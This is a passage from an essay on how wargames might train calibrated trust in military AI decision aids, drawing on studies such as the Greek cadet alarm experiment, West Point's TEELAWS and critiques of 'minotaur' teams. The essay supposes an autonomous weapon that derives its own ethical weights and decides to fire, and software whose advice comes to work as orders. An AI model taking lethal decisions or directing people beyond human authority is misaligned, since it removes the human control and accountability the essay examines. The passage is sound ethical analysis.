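All of this concerns distinction. Suppose two families are sheltering in the grain store. The probability that the trucks are launchers is still 0.968, but the strike may be disproportionate and therefore unlawful. As *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out, proportionality will often require a force to hold fire even when its weapons can destroy the target. Bayesian reasoning can help to estimate how likely it is that people are inside and how many a strike would kill, but no further evidence of that kind will establish how many deaths would be excessive to destroy three launchers.

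### A gate and an alarm

Two other aids give much simpler forms of advice on whether a strike is lawful, and people have tried both in simulations or exercises.

The Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, a Canadian-led tool, checks a proposed strike, lethal or not, against the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and standard procedures. Its steps include positively identifying the target and estimating collateral damage. The tool then advises the people who have authority to decide, and an operator can't release the weapon until the tool has completed every step successfully.

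The tool was part of a command system that combined new technologies from four nations. In a large international exercise, one operator used the system to control unmanned vehicles in the air, on the ground, at sea and under water. The exercise assessed how useful and effective the technologies were and how well they worked together. Military participants named the tool as one of the system's three main strengths and as its most trustworthy new technology. They also said it reduced the operator's stress.

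This is encouraging for anyone who worries that soldiers will refuse such help, but it does not show that their trust was calibrated, because participants can rate a tool highly without being able to tell when it is wrong. To learn about over-trust, the organisers would have had to let the tool clear some unlawful strikes and see whether the operator noticed. The reduced stress may have come from the tool doing tedious checks that people get wrong when they are tired, or from operators feeling that the decision was no longer really theirs.

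A gate suits rules that have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the right person has approved the strike, better than it suits proportionality. The tool can confirm that someone has estimated the collateral damage, but a person must still judge whether that damage would be excessive, and a row of completed steps may make it look as though someone already has.

The other aid was an alarm. *Exploring Enhanced Military Ethics and Legal Compliance through Automated Insights* (Lekea, Lekeas and Topalnakos, 2023) describes a pilot experiment at the Hellenic Air Force Academy in Greece. It involved 183 people between 2021 and 2023, all of whom had completed courses in applied ethics and international humanitarian law.

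In the main part, 113 second-year cadets played a first-person shooting game. They saw photographs of possible targets and had to decide quickly whether to fire. Combatants might wear uniforms or behave aggressively, civilians might cower or run for cover, and some combatants used civilians as human shields. The game had three levels, with 100, 250 and 500 photographs. Cadets had 25 seconds for each photograph at the easiest level and 15 at the hardest. Harming civilians could cause the mission to fail.

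Of these cadets, 52 relied on their own knowledge and training. The other 61 wore a headset that sounded a sharp alarm when it was not obvious whether they should fire and the situation probably called for restraint. The alarm did not come with a score or reasons.

The unaided cadets fired at targets they should have left alone at rates of 9%, 11% and 17% across the three levels. Among the cadets with the headset, 78% followed its suggestions, 62% valued the support and 16% worried that it influenced them too much. Twenty-eight percent felt rushed. Many said afterwards that they might have chosen differently with more time.

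Lekea and colleagues don't give the matching error rates for the cadets with the headset, so we can't tell whether the alarm prevented any unlawful shots. They also don't mention assigning cadets to the two groups at random. They report that the algorithm was successful 86% of the time. If that means 86% of its suggestions were right, about one in seven was wrong. The results don't show whether the 78% of cadets who followed the alarm also followed it when it was wrong, so we can't tell whether those cadets relied on it too much.

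Across the whole experiment, 76% of participants said they did not trust AI to make decisions, and they wanted a proven success rate above 95% before accepting its suggestions. Yet most of the cadets who had the headset followed it. The two results don't describe the same group, because the 76% includes people who never used the alarm. Together, though, they fit Lee and See's point that people who are short of time can rely on a system they distrust.

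Twenty-six postgraduate students in philosophy and law could choose whether to use the AI, and only 10 did. Of those, 84% reported that it influenced them, but only 22% followed every suggestion. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 10, so they may be averages over several rounds. Most of the 16 who declined were reluctant to trust AI with decisions that had ethical or legal implications. People who choose an aid probably differ from people who are given one, so a wargame that makes the score optional will mostly yield data on players who already like it.

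Lekea and colleagues also had 44 older cadets plan an operation against terrorists in a crowded London shopping district, with a human legal adviser on hand. Of these cadets, 89% consulted the adviser and only 4% went against the advice. People evidently defer to legal advice from humans as well as from machines. But the cadets could question the adviser, which they could not do with the headset. Even so, 72% said they would rather talk the situation over with a comrade than rely on the adviser alone.

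Another weakness of an alarm that only ever signals the need for restraint is that players may come to treat its silence as permission to fire. This would be automation bias, since the software might just have missed something.

| | Perceptronics model | Canadian-led tool | Greek headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | A score, the main factors and advice on reducing uncertainty | A check of each step before the weapon can fire | An alarm that calls for restraint |
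| Who tried it | Participants in initial trials | Military participants in a multinational exercise | 61 cadets and 10 postgraduates in a shooting game |
| Reported result | The team calls the trials successful | Participants rated it among the system's top three strengths | 78% of the cadets followed it |

### Whose values are in the number?

A score can make a moral disagreement look like a measurement. According to War on the Rocks, an outlet for writing on defence, a decision-maker who compares the benefit of destroying a missile with the harm of killing bystanders must put both on a single scale, which assigns a value to lives and to the military objective. Once the software has done this, the player sees a figure such as 0.72 and may never think about those values.

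The choice of weights can determine whether a strike is permitted. In an illustrative case, a proposed strike scores 0.9 for protecting the player's own troops and 0.3 for proportionality. If protecting the troops has a weight of 0.7 and proportionality 0.3, the strike scores 0.72 overall. If the weights are swapped, it scores 0.48. With a threshold of 0.6, the same strike is permitted under the first weights and forbidden under the second.

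Someone has to choose the weights for an ethical score. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) explores deriving them from data. The paper compares data-driven weights with ones that people chose, using an invented case in which an autonomous weapon weighs force protection against proportionality. It also suggests that a weapon could run through many simulated scenarios, derive the weights for itself and then decide whether to fire. Data may help identify which attributes distinguish one scenario from another, but they can't establish how much a civilian life ought to count. A commander who adopted such weights would be accepting a moral position that nobody had argued for.

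In the Perceptronics design, people set the preferences and thresholds, which is a good answer to part of this objection. A threshold can also make a hidden value explicit. Suppose a commander thinks firing on farmers is 19 times as bad as letting the launchers escape. A strike is then worthwhile only if the probability p that the target is lawful satisfies p > 19(1 − p), or p > 0.95. A threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a ratio of 9, and one of 0.99 to a ratio of 99. A commander who picks 0.95 because it sounds careful has therefore adopted the ratio of 19, intentionally or not.

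This could work well in a wargame. Two players who set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 will disagree about a strike that scores 0.968, and they can see that they disagree about how bad a mistake would be, not about what is in the trucks. An umpire could ask each of them to defend their ratio. An aid that runs on a large language model may have no such setting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) finds differences between models large enough that choosing one for military decision support amounts to choosing an acceptable level of legal and moral risk. The officer who buys the software makes that choice, and the player may not know that it was made.

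Visible factors are a weaker safeguard than thresholds. A sensitivity analysis can rank only the factors that the designers thought to include. For example, trucks may queue outside every grain store in the district because it is harvest time. If the model doesn't include the season, the player will see a list of reasons with the most important one missing. A display of factors also can't replace technical education, which players may need to judge the list. Chapa argues that the two broad ways to reduce uncertainty when AI informs proportionality judgements are to improve the algorithm and to teach commanders enough about the technology to recognise and predict its failures.

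A single number also hides the difference between having no evidence and having conflicting evidence. Suppose one sensor strongly indicates launchers, with a ratio of 20, and another indicates farm trucks just as strongly, with a ratio of 1/20. They cancel out, and the probability returns to its starting value of 0.60. The player should send a drone if there is no evidence, but find out which sensor is faulty if the evidence conflicts. Couch and Miller propose a display for identifying aircraft that would distinguish these situations. It shows belief, disbelief and ignorance for each sensor as well as the overall result, so a pilot can see where the sensors conflict and decide which to rely on. They report no trial with pilots.

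Lekea and colleagues observed that participants seemed to treat the AI as an opinion leader more than as a supporting tool, which supports the worry about deference. But the alarm in their experiment gave no reasons, so the experiment doesn't test whether showing reasons would make people defer less. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study that found that trust in military AI varied with people's predispositions, the stakes they perceived and the information the interface gave them. A reader commenting on Schneier's post took the study to show that people generally trusted AI more in targeting decisions when they could see more of its inputs. If that is right, showing players the factors behind a score would help those who trust a good aid too little, but it could also make a bad aid more persuasive.

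One safeguard would be to adapt the reasons to each player's level of trust, as Srinivasan and Thomason's AI did. For example, a player who had accepted the last ten recommendations without opening the data would see the strongest argument against the eleventh before seeing its ethical score.

A wargame could test whether showing reasons helps. Players would face the same set of strikes, some with deliberately wrong recommendations about whether the target was lawful. One group would see only the recommendations, a second would also see the score, and a third would see the score and its factors. If the third group rejected more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones, the reasons would be helping players judge when to trust the software, as the Perceptronics team hopes. If it accepted more of both, the reasons would mainly be making the software more convincing.

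## The view that players should learn what to delegate

An ethical score helps only once someone has proposed a strike. By then a commander has usually decided which tasks to give the machine, and with an autonomous weapon there may be no later decision to make. Several officers and researchers therefore want commanders to learn to delegate well. On this view, a player who understands what a system can and can't do will give it the tasks it does well and keep the rest, and so will trust it about the right amount for each task.

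Hurley (2026), in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, applies this to the uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside US fighters. Hurley, a fighter pilot, points out that a flight lead who gives a wingman a task can stop thinking about it, because the wingman will grasp what the order implies. A machine won't, so planners should decide before the mission which authorities to hand over. They might let an uncrewed aircraft contribute sensor data to identify a contact, but have people declare the contact hostile and clear the shot.

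Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, argues that people exercise most of their judgement over an autonomous weapon before they activate it. Deveraux wants the military to certify operators and to give command staffs a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may run without human contact. One possible restriction would forbid autonomous weapons from attacking wheeled vehicles easily confused with civilian ones. That rule would remove the three trucks by the grain store from such a weapon's possible targets before the game began. However, Deveraux prefers limits that commanders set for each operation to sweeping bans.

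*Meaningful human command* (2023) treats these limits as a contract. Trusting the system means believing that it and its developer will keep to the agreed terms, which lawyers can examine after an incident. The chapter acknowledges the weak point of this approach, which is behaviour that emerges in use and that no term explains.

### West Point's TEELAWS project

The most developed training tool of this kind is the West Point software that uses the Perceptronics score. It is called TEELAWS, short for Training Ethical Employment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, and cadets built it with the company. According to Bartelt, the project began in August 2024 as a literature review of what a commander needs in order to exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that US policy requires. The cadets' answer was a "Theory of Moral Agency" with four parts, each matched to a part of the software:

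- **Understanding:** knowing the weapon's capabilities and limitations and the relevant facts of the scenario, which cadets learn from lessons.
- **Appreciation:** Bartelt doesn't define this. The list resembles the four abilities that psychiatrists commonly look for when judging whether a patient can consent to treatment, where appreciation means recognising that the facts apply to one's own situation.
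- **Choice:** deciding how to use the weapon alongside human teams, given the terrain and the enemy. Cadets practise this in tactical decision games, which are short scenarios that end in a decision.
- **Reasoning:** reflecting on the decision afterwards with the help of coaching and "mental models" for thinking about delegation.

The coaching concentrates on the facts that most influence the score. For example, if the score for an artillery strike depended mainly on whether villagers had left, the coaching could direct the cadet's attention to that rather than to the calibre of the guns.

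West Point tried something similar in 2019. The West Point Association of Graduates' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) describes how cadets in three sections of an introductory ethics course learned to program robots with ethics and then fought battles with them on a simulated battlefield. In TEELAWS, cadets act as commanders instead of programmers.

Neither West Point nor Perceptronics appears to have published any results on what cadets learn from TEELAWS. Major Grace Ryan, who advised the cadets, told Bartelt that the coaching helped her classes discuss whether the tasks they had delegated matched the weapon's capabilities. She also said she thinks it prepares cadets to use their judgement. Her impression is useful, but there is no comparison with a class that discussed the same scenarios without the software. The cadets who built TEELAWS hope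 the Army will use it in every basic course for new officers.

### An ambush in a tension table

The project teaches delegation mainly through the "tension table". The player breaks a mission into subtasks, assigns each to the weapon, a human team or the commander, and checks whether each assignment suits the one carrying it out. Bartelt mentions an ambush as an example but doesn't include a table for it, so the details here are illustrative.

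A platoon plans to ambush a column of armoured vehicles on a forest road. The platoon has an autonomous ground weapon that can watch the road, classify vehicles and fire. The player knows from the briefing that the weapon identifies tracked armour well but confuses military trucks with civilian ones, that it is noisy when it moves, and that its makers have barely tested it on people on foot.

| Subtask | First assigned to | Relevant fact | Revised assignment |
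|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the road for six hours | Weapon | It doesn't tire | Weapon |
| Move into position | Weapon, at dawn | It is noisy | Weapon, the night before |
| Identify vehicles | Weapon | It is good with tracked armour, poor with trucks | Weapon for armour, human team for trucks |
| Start the ambush | Commander | The commander knows what else is happening nearby | Commander |
| Fire on vehicles | Weapon | It is accurate within a fixed sector | Weapon, in that sector, for ten minutes |
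| Stop firing if people surrender | Nobody | It has had little testing on people | Human team, with a way to stop the weapon |

Players are most likely to forget the last subtask, deciding when to stop firing, because plans for an ambush are mostly about when to start. A player who delegates firing to the weapon also delegates stopping by default. A human team can take over that job only if it can see the enemy surrender and has a working link to the weapon. If the enemy jams the radio, the team cannot tell the weapon to stop. Given that risk, the player might restrict the weapon to moving armoured vehicles, so that crews who climb out are not among its targets, or leave it out of the ambush.

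DroneXL (2026) reports that Russian troops near Kharkiv surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot, with no Ukrainian soldier in the engagement zone. People were presumably controlling those machines, so the episode doesn't show that a weapon can recognise a surrender by itself. Deveraux expects technology to solve this problem eventually, but also cites two philosophers who see the difficulty. Leonard Kahn holds that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant. Robert Sparrow thinks such judgements often depend on political context, but he accepts that robots could plausibly recognise surrender in several other types of warfare, and that people could use autonomous weapons ethically where the question seldom comes up. Sparrow's concession fits the tension table because it makes the answer depend on the task.

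Listing subtasks can also expose a weakness that an overall success rate would hide. Suppose the weapon handles 97% of vehicles correctly but only 60% of surrenders, and a player watches it handle 48 vehicles and 2 surrenders. On average it would get about 96% of these cases right, which would probably impress the player despite the weapon's high error rate on surrenders.

In a field study at West Point, cadets had to discover a mismatch for themselves. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe how researchers gave platoons a robot dog called Spot during an exercise involving 357 cadets, with only a couple of minutes to explain it. The cadets gave Spot spoken orders, while a researcher secretly steered it by remote control so that it seemed to obey on its own.

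Many of the platoons that had to raid a group of buildings sent Spot ahead to scout, and it set off a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a casualty in the exercise. Other platoons, which had to attack an enemy vehicle after a long hike through thick woods, abandoned Spot because they found it too loud, too slow and poor on rough ground. A tension table could have shown them before they set out that Spot was a poor fit for this mission, provided somebody had told them how loud and slow it was.

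Even in the raid, most cadets did not trust Spot enough to use it until near the end, and some platoons never gave it an order. Many cadets found learning about a robot too much on top of a stressful exercise. Segars and Rovira don't say how many platoons used it or how often. The robot was also unarmed, so none of the cadets had to delegate a decision about whom to shoot. But the contrast between the two missions is good evidence that one general level of trust in a robot is not very useful.

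### Knowing why a weapon acts

A player can fill in a tension table by learning what a weapon usually does. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that this is not enough for a weapon that is really autonomous. In slides on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they distinguish "thin" trust, which rests on knowing what something will do, from "thick" trust, which rests on knowing why. Their argument goes roughly like this:

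1. Soldiers need only thin trust in ordinary equipment. A rifle has to be predictable and reliable, and it has no reasons for what it does beyond its mechanism.
2. They need thick trust in each other, because battles change quickly and training can't cover every situation. A soldier who knows a comrade's values and beliefs can still anticipate what the comrade will do in a new one.
3. An autonomous weapon adapts to changing situations, so it isn't predictable enough for thin trust.
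4. Soldiers don't know why it acts as it does, and the ways militaries now buy weapons and train people to use them give soldiers no means of finding out.
5. Soldiers therefore have no route to the trust they would need to use such a weapon properly.

Paradoxically, it follows that the more autonomous weapons are, the less soldiers can trust them, at least for weapons of the near future. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing in advance what it will classify as hostile. To trust the robot in a surprising situation, that person needs to know what it prioritises.

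If this is right, the facts in the ambush table justify delegation only in conditions like those of the tests. The player should also find out whether the weapon fires or holds fire when its identification of a target is uncertain, since that will affect whether it fires on a vehicle nobody anticipated.

Roff and Danks propose three changes and think all three may be necessary. A specialist soldier could act as the weapon's handler, as with military animals. The whole unit could train with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Militaries could also change how they develop and buy weapons so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. (A British training card, *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, attributes a different list to them: better training, transparent design and continuing evaluation.) A wargame could help with the handler and the unit training,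 but it can't change how militaries buy weapons.

The hardest claim to accept is that a soldier should understand a weapon's values and beliefs. Roff and Danks themselves say that such weapons have no human beliefs, desires or reasons. A soldier could instead learn which outcomes the designers told the system to pursue or avoid, and how it trades them off. This would still be valuable, and it might well give the soldier reason to trust the weapon less. Deveraux doubts that militaries will always be able to explain how machine-learning systems reach their decisions, and expects them to rely more on audits afterwards.

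### Players as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Nathan Gabriel Wood also compares AI systems to animals, but he largely drops the demand that operators know why a system acts as it does. Soldiers trust dogs and other people, even though the minds of both are opaque to them. Wood thinks this trust comes from familiarity. A handler who has worked with a dog for months can sense when it is about to misbehave without being able to say how, and Wood wants operators of opaque AI systems to develop the same feel for them.

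Handlers would therefore work with a system throughout its life. While engineers train it, handlers would see the data and the system's mistakes, and would try to trick or "break" it to find its limits. In the field, officers would give orders to the handler, who would have to judge whether the system could lawfully carry them out, and to halt the strike if it couldn't. Afterwards, handlers would help find the causes of errors and have a say in any retraining. The handler would be responsible for what the system does, so someone would always be accountable for a bad strike.

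Wood doesn't discuss wargames, though the idea of soldiers training robots in game environments goes back at least to an article in Government Executive (2020). Under the proposal, one player in the artillery game would become the aid's handler and spend a session before the game trying to fool it, perhaps by covering farm trucks with tarpaulins or parking launchers among harvesters. During play, the commander could use the aid only through the handler, who could refuse. Afterward, the handler would help correct the aid for the next game.

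The weakness of this view is that familiarity can increase trust without making it more accurate. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Some of the owners' trust is presumably misplaced. Wood concedes in a footnote that trust based on familiarity may not lead directly to better predictions, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

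A wargame could test a handler's instincts by asking, before each recommendation appears, whether the aid will get it wrong. Suppose the aid is wrong in 10 of 50 cases, and the handler predicts 12 errors and is right about 8 of them. Picking 12 cases at random would catch 2.4 errors on average, so this handler has learned something. But if a player who had only read the manual also caught 8 errors with 12 predictions, the sessions spent fooling the aid would have added nothing.

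The comparison with dogs also has limits, as Wood acknowledges. A frightened dog makes one mistake, but a fault in networked software can affect every weapon that runs it, so a player who sees one copy fail should immediately trust the others less. Handlers may also become too attached to their robots. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who tearfully asked a repair shop to put his robot "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests that handlers could get to know a program that moves between vehicles, which would make it easier to sacrifice a vehicle.

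Hurley and Wood agree that people must remain responsible but disagree about how people should think of the machine. Wood wants handlers to view it as a collaborator, even though it isn't an agent. Hurley, drawing on Roff's more recent work, rejects talk of human-machine "teaming" because it spreads responsibility around, and prefers to say that the machine augments a person. A wargame could easily test whether this difference matters. Half the players would read a briefing that called the aid a partner, and the other half would read one that called it an instrument. The umpires could then compare how often each group overruled the aid and whom they blamed for a bad strike.

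### Time, updates and playing to the score

All of this takes time that players may not have. Suppose a player wants to be 95% confident that a weapon mishandles fewer than 1% of surrenders. Even if the weapon never makes a mistake, the player must watch it handle about 300 surrenders (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). At two minutes each, that takes ten hours for one row of one table. Handlers who deliberately look for failures can find them faster, but they won't know how common those failures are.

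Deveraux proposes training specialists, with a formal qualification modelled on the Army's course for soldiers who direct fire from several services. It combines classroom work with graded simulated missions. A wargame could supply some of those missions, but probably not all the training. Hurley calls simulators necessary but insufficient, because real flights expose friction and unexpected behaviour that simulations can't fully reproduce. He criticises Air Force plans to save money by training with uncrewed aircraft mostly in simulation.

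The system may also change after the player has learned about it. Hurley notes that the models behind such systems keep changing during testing as new data comes in. A player who spent ten hours learning how version 3 handles surrenders may know little about version 4. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to review training periodically, but an update can arrive between reviews. A stricter rule would suspend an operator's certification for any task that an update might have affected until the operator had tried that task again.

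Games could prepare players for updates that change what a weapon does well. Between two rounds, the organisers could announce an update that improves the weapon's handling of trucks but makes it worse at something else, then see which rows the players recheck in their tables. Players may well fail to adjust, since people in Scielzo and Lin's simulator did not significantly change their trust when the accuracy of the advice changed during a mission.

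The objection that applies most directly to TEELAWS is that players may learn to satisfy the software. The coaching tells them which facts move the score, so they can raise it without thinking any harder about the strike. A cadet might discover that plans score better when a person confirms the target, and add a person to every plan, including one that leaves that person five seconds to decide. The table would look responsible, but it would give somebody a job that nobody could do. (Whether leaning on a score also erodes moral skill is a separate worry.)

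The kind of class discussion Ryan describes offers some protection, because an instructor can ask what the person would do in those five seconds. Boston Graf, the cadet who led the project, told Bartelt that in most cases the ethical decision is also the best tactical one. If that held in every scenario, a player who cared only about winning would score well on ethics, and the instructor could not tell that player from one who cared about the law. Some scenarios should therefore put players at a tactical disadvantage if they make the lawful choice.

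The final test should also exclude the software. Players could train with the score and then fill in tension tables for new missions without it. Experienced officers and lawyers who hadn't seen the software's output would judge the tables. If players who trained with the score did no better than players who trained without it, their higher training scores would mean only that they had learned how the software worked.

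## The view that trust is the wrong thing to adjust

Showing players a record, giving them an ethical score and teaching them to delegate are all ways to improve how people trust a machine. Some critics think this effort is misdirected, however well it works. They make four independent arguments.

### The politics of trust

Troath (2024, *Critical Military Studies*) studied the language of trust and ethics in American, British and Australian defence documents on robots, autonomous systems and AI. In *Trusting technology to wage war*, Troath argues that this language has a political effect, because while officials discuss how to build ethical and trustworthy weapons, they don't have to discuss whom they will use them against, or why.

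The documents often assume that trustworthy systems will arrive. The Royal Australian Navy's strategy, for example, states that the navy "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities". The documents also treat "trustworthy" and "ethical" as if each guaranteed the other, and they contrast their own side's care with the supposed carelessness of adversaries.

The criticism applies directly to ethical capability as a wargame would define it. Suppose the three trucks really are launchers, and they belong to a militia defending its valley against an unjust invasion by the player's own side. The aid identifies them correctly, and the strike complies with the law of armed conflict. The player's trust in the aid is perfectly calibrated, but the player's army still shouldn't be in the valley. *Algorithmic Warfare* raises a similar problem about targets, arguing that militaries claim precision but are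 vague about the grounds on which they decide that someone is a threat. In *Probabilities towards death*, Emery argues that US military decision-making has moved from practical judgement towards computation, which turns ethical and political dilemmas into quantities to solve for.

Troath's evidence is narrower than her conclusion. She concentrated on documents that use the language of trust, so they can't show how far that language dominates defence policy as a whole. She also acknowledges that she hasn't traced its effect on decisions or audiences. An AI strategy is an odd place to look for the justification of a war, and people still argue about what AI should be used for. Defense.info's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted access to its Claude model, citing mass surveillance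 and autonomous weapons.

Still, the argument is useful because it shows a fault in how a game might keep score. A player who switches the aid off because the operation seems wrong would score as badly as the one who rejected all 100 recommendations in the earlier example. Designers should let players refuse to use the system or challenge the mission before it begins, and should record their reasons so that nobody mistakes an objection to the war for distrust of the software. An artillery commander has little say over which wars to fight, so the larger questions belong in games where people play ministers, senior commanders and the valley's residents.

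### Who answers for a bad strike

Critics say that software can't earn moral trust, because it has no beliefs to be honest about and can't answer for what it does. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast, Sparrow points out that computers won't feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain a death to the family. Even supporters of autonomous weapons can agree. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that machines cannot commit war crimes and can only malfunction or make mistakes.

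This leads to what philosophers call the responsibility gap. Suppose an autonomous weapon behaves in a way nobody intended and destroys a farm truck, killing someone. The programmer couldn't have foreseen it, the commander had no reason to expect it, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. It seems that nobody can fairly be blamed for the death, though a human soldier might have had to answer for it.

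*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) replies that any such gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, suspect that the law will eventually assign responsibility to some human further up the chain of command. That would settle who is held responsible for the mistake, but not whether they deserve to be. A commander punished for a fault that no reasonable inspection would have found has a fair complaint. Institutions can avoid much of this by deciding beforehand who must test the weapon, who may activate it and who must stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, want humans to remain the "fail-safe actor", "accountability attractor" and "moral agency enactor", which roughly means that people catch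 failures, answer for the results and make the moral decisions.

If the critics are right, moral trust should be placed in the people who build and command the system. Troath describes an Australian defence report, co-written by Devitt, that divides trust in a "human-AI system" into competence and integrity. Integrity requires a system that "intends to be ethical", which makes little sense for software alone but more sense if the system includes engineers and officers. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne, in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, do describe AI as a set of relations between components, not as a single actor.

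A wargame can include some of the people behind a decision aid. One participant could play the engineer who set the aid's threshold for civilian harm, with secret instructions that sometimes include hiding a failed test. The player using the aid would question the engineer before deciding how far to rely on it. After a bad strike, the umpires would hold an inquiry at which somebody has to answer for it. Surveys should then ask whether players trust the engineer to be honest, since asking whether the aid is sincere is likely to produce confused answers. Calibration is still necessary because players can trust a manufacturer too much, just as they can its product.

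### The moral buffer and moral deskilling

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. Her clearest example is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. But if it is usually right, overworked staff may come to trust it and treat its prediction as the decision, telling themselves that the computer turned off the life support.

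The evidence for the buffer is mostly indirect. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving someone electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person and 35% when they couldn't. This is evidence about the effect of distance, since no computer was giving advice. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors but weren't deciding whether to harm anyone.

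Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, suggests that the opposite could happen. An operator may become so "enmeshed" with an autonomous weapon that an unlawful killing by the weapon feels like their own, much as a commander feels responsible for what Marines do out of sight. This could cause moral injury, the lasting damage to conscience that can follow from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. Alexander's argument is also theoretical, and both effects could occur in different people.

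Cummings also cites a flight-simulation study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people who had to justify their strategies and results showed less automation bias and performed better overall. Umpires could therefore tell players at the start that they will have to defend each strike in person. They could also make one named player responsible for each decision, because people tend to feel less responsible in groups. Measuring the buffer would be harder, because a wargame already puts players at a distance from any harm. Cummings criticised a missile-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, and many wargames look even friendlier. Designers would need to compare players with and without the aid in the same game to isolate its effect.

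The other worry is that soldiers' moral judgement will erode over years of relying on machines. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that soldiers learn this judgement by practising it, getting things wrong and hearing from people who are better at it. To overrule a machine's decision about force, a person needs experience making such decisions. If the machine makes nearly all of them, nobody gets that experience, and human supervisors become less and less qualified. Vallor calls this moral deskilling. She thinks it would be a loss even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people, because the restraint that separates soldiers from mercenaries or criminals depends on moral skill.

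Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, make much the same argument from Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). They say that officers form their character by what they repeatedly do, including deferring. Neither article measures loss of skill, and Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it.

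Ringquist and Thompson recommend that officers train on staff work both with and without AI. In a wargame, umpires could make the aid fail for a round, or have players write down their own judgement before seeing its recommendation. The umpires could then track whether players' unaided judgement gets worse from one game to the next. However, Vallor says it is "highly questionable" whether wargames or simulators have the richness and moral gravity to produce genuine virtue. She may well be right about virtue, which on her account requires a firm character and the right motives as well as skill. A game could still exercise some of that skill, such as noticing that a recommendation ignores the families in the grain store.

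### Working for the machine

Sparrow and Henschke think the minotaur, which has a monster's head and a human body, is a better image for human-machine teams than the centaur. Militaries often use the centaur to picture a human head directing a powerful mechanical body. But AI has advanced faster at choosing targets and setting priorities than robots have at digging, carrying or clearing a building. In many teams, then, the machine will do the thinking and people will do the physical work, as they already do in Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and where to find it. An artillery crew that loads and fires at targets chosen by software is an example of a minotaur.

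No general has to decide that the machine is in charge. The change can happen in stages:

1. An aid proves generally reliable, so soldiers get into the habit of following it.
2. It draws on more sensors than any soldier can see, so contradicting it often means being wrong.
3. Being wrong endangers comrades, so a soldier who ignores the advice looks reckless.
4. The advice acquires the force of an order, though it still appears on the screen as a recommendation.

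Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some weapons with a human "in the loop" have already reached this point, including a US system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds.

Good calibration would not prevent this and might speed it up. Suppose an aid judges strikes correctly 99% of the time, a player working alone does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, on average, the aid will be right and the player wrong 99 times, and the player will be right and the aid wrong 9 times. The aid is therefore right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. Unless the player can recognise the cases where the aid is wrong, a perfectly calibrated player should always defer to it.

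Whether people defer to automation varies a great deal. Cummings describes an experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed incorrect automated directives although they could have checked them. But Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found no such deference among 81 Australian officer cadets. The cadets watched filmed scenes as if through the sight of a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels statistically significantly changed how often cadets chose correctly. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong. The cadets could also see for themselves whether the person held a rifle or a camera, whereas an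 artillery player who has only the aid's description of three distant trucks can't check it by eye.

Sparrow and Henschke are ambivalent about minotaurs. They accept that such teams may win battles and reduce deaths from friendly fire. They find it hard to object that a machine would treat soldiers as mere tools, since human commanders also send people to die for larger purposes. Yet they feel that something is wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to die, and they leave the conflict unresolved.

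Umpires could judge whether advice has become an order by looking at the consequences of refusing it. If players must explain to a superior why they rejected the aid's advice, but not why they accepted it, the aid has some of a commander's authority. A game could make both choices equally burdensome and see whether refusals rise. In the podcast, Henschke proposes teaching soldiers when to question an AI's commands, much as militaries learned to teach the law of armed conflict. Players could practise on an AI that openly gives orders, some of them unlawful. Wargames could also help bring about minotaurs, because AI learns well from playing a game many times. Sparrow and Henschke expect that accurate enough simulations would make it possible to develop AI that directs real operations.

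### Players will rely on these systems anyway

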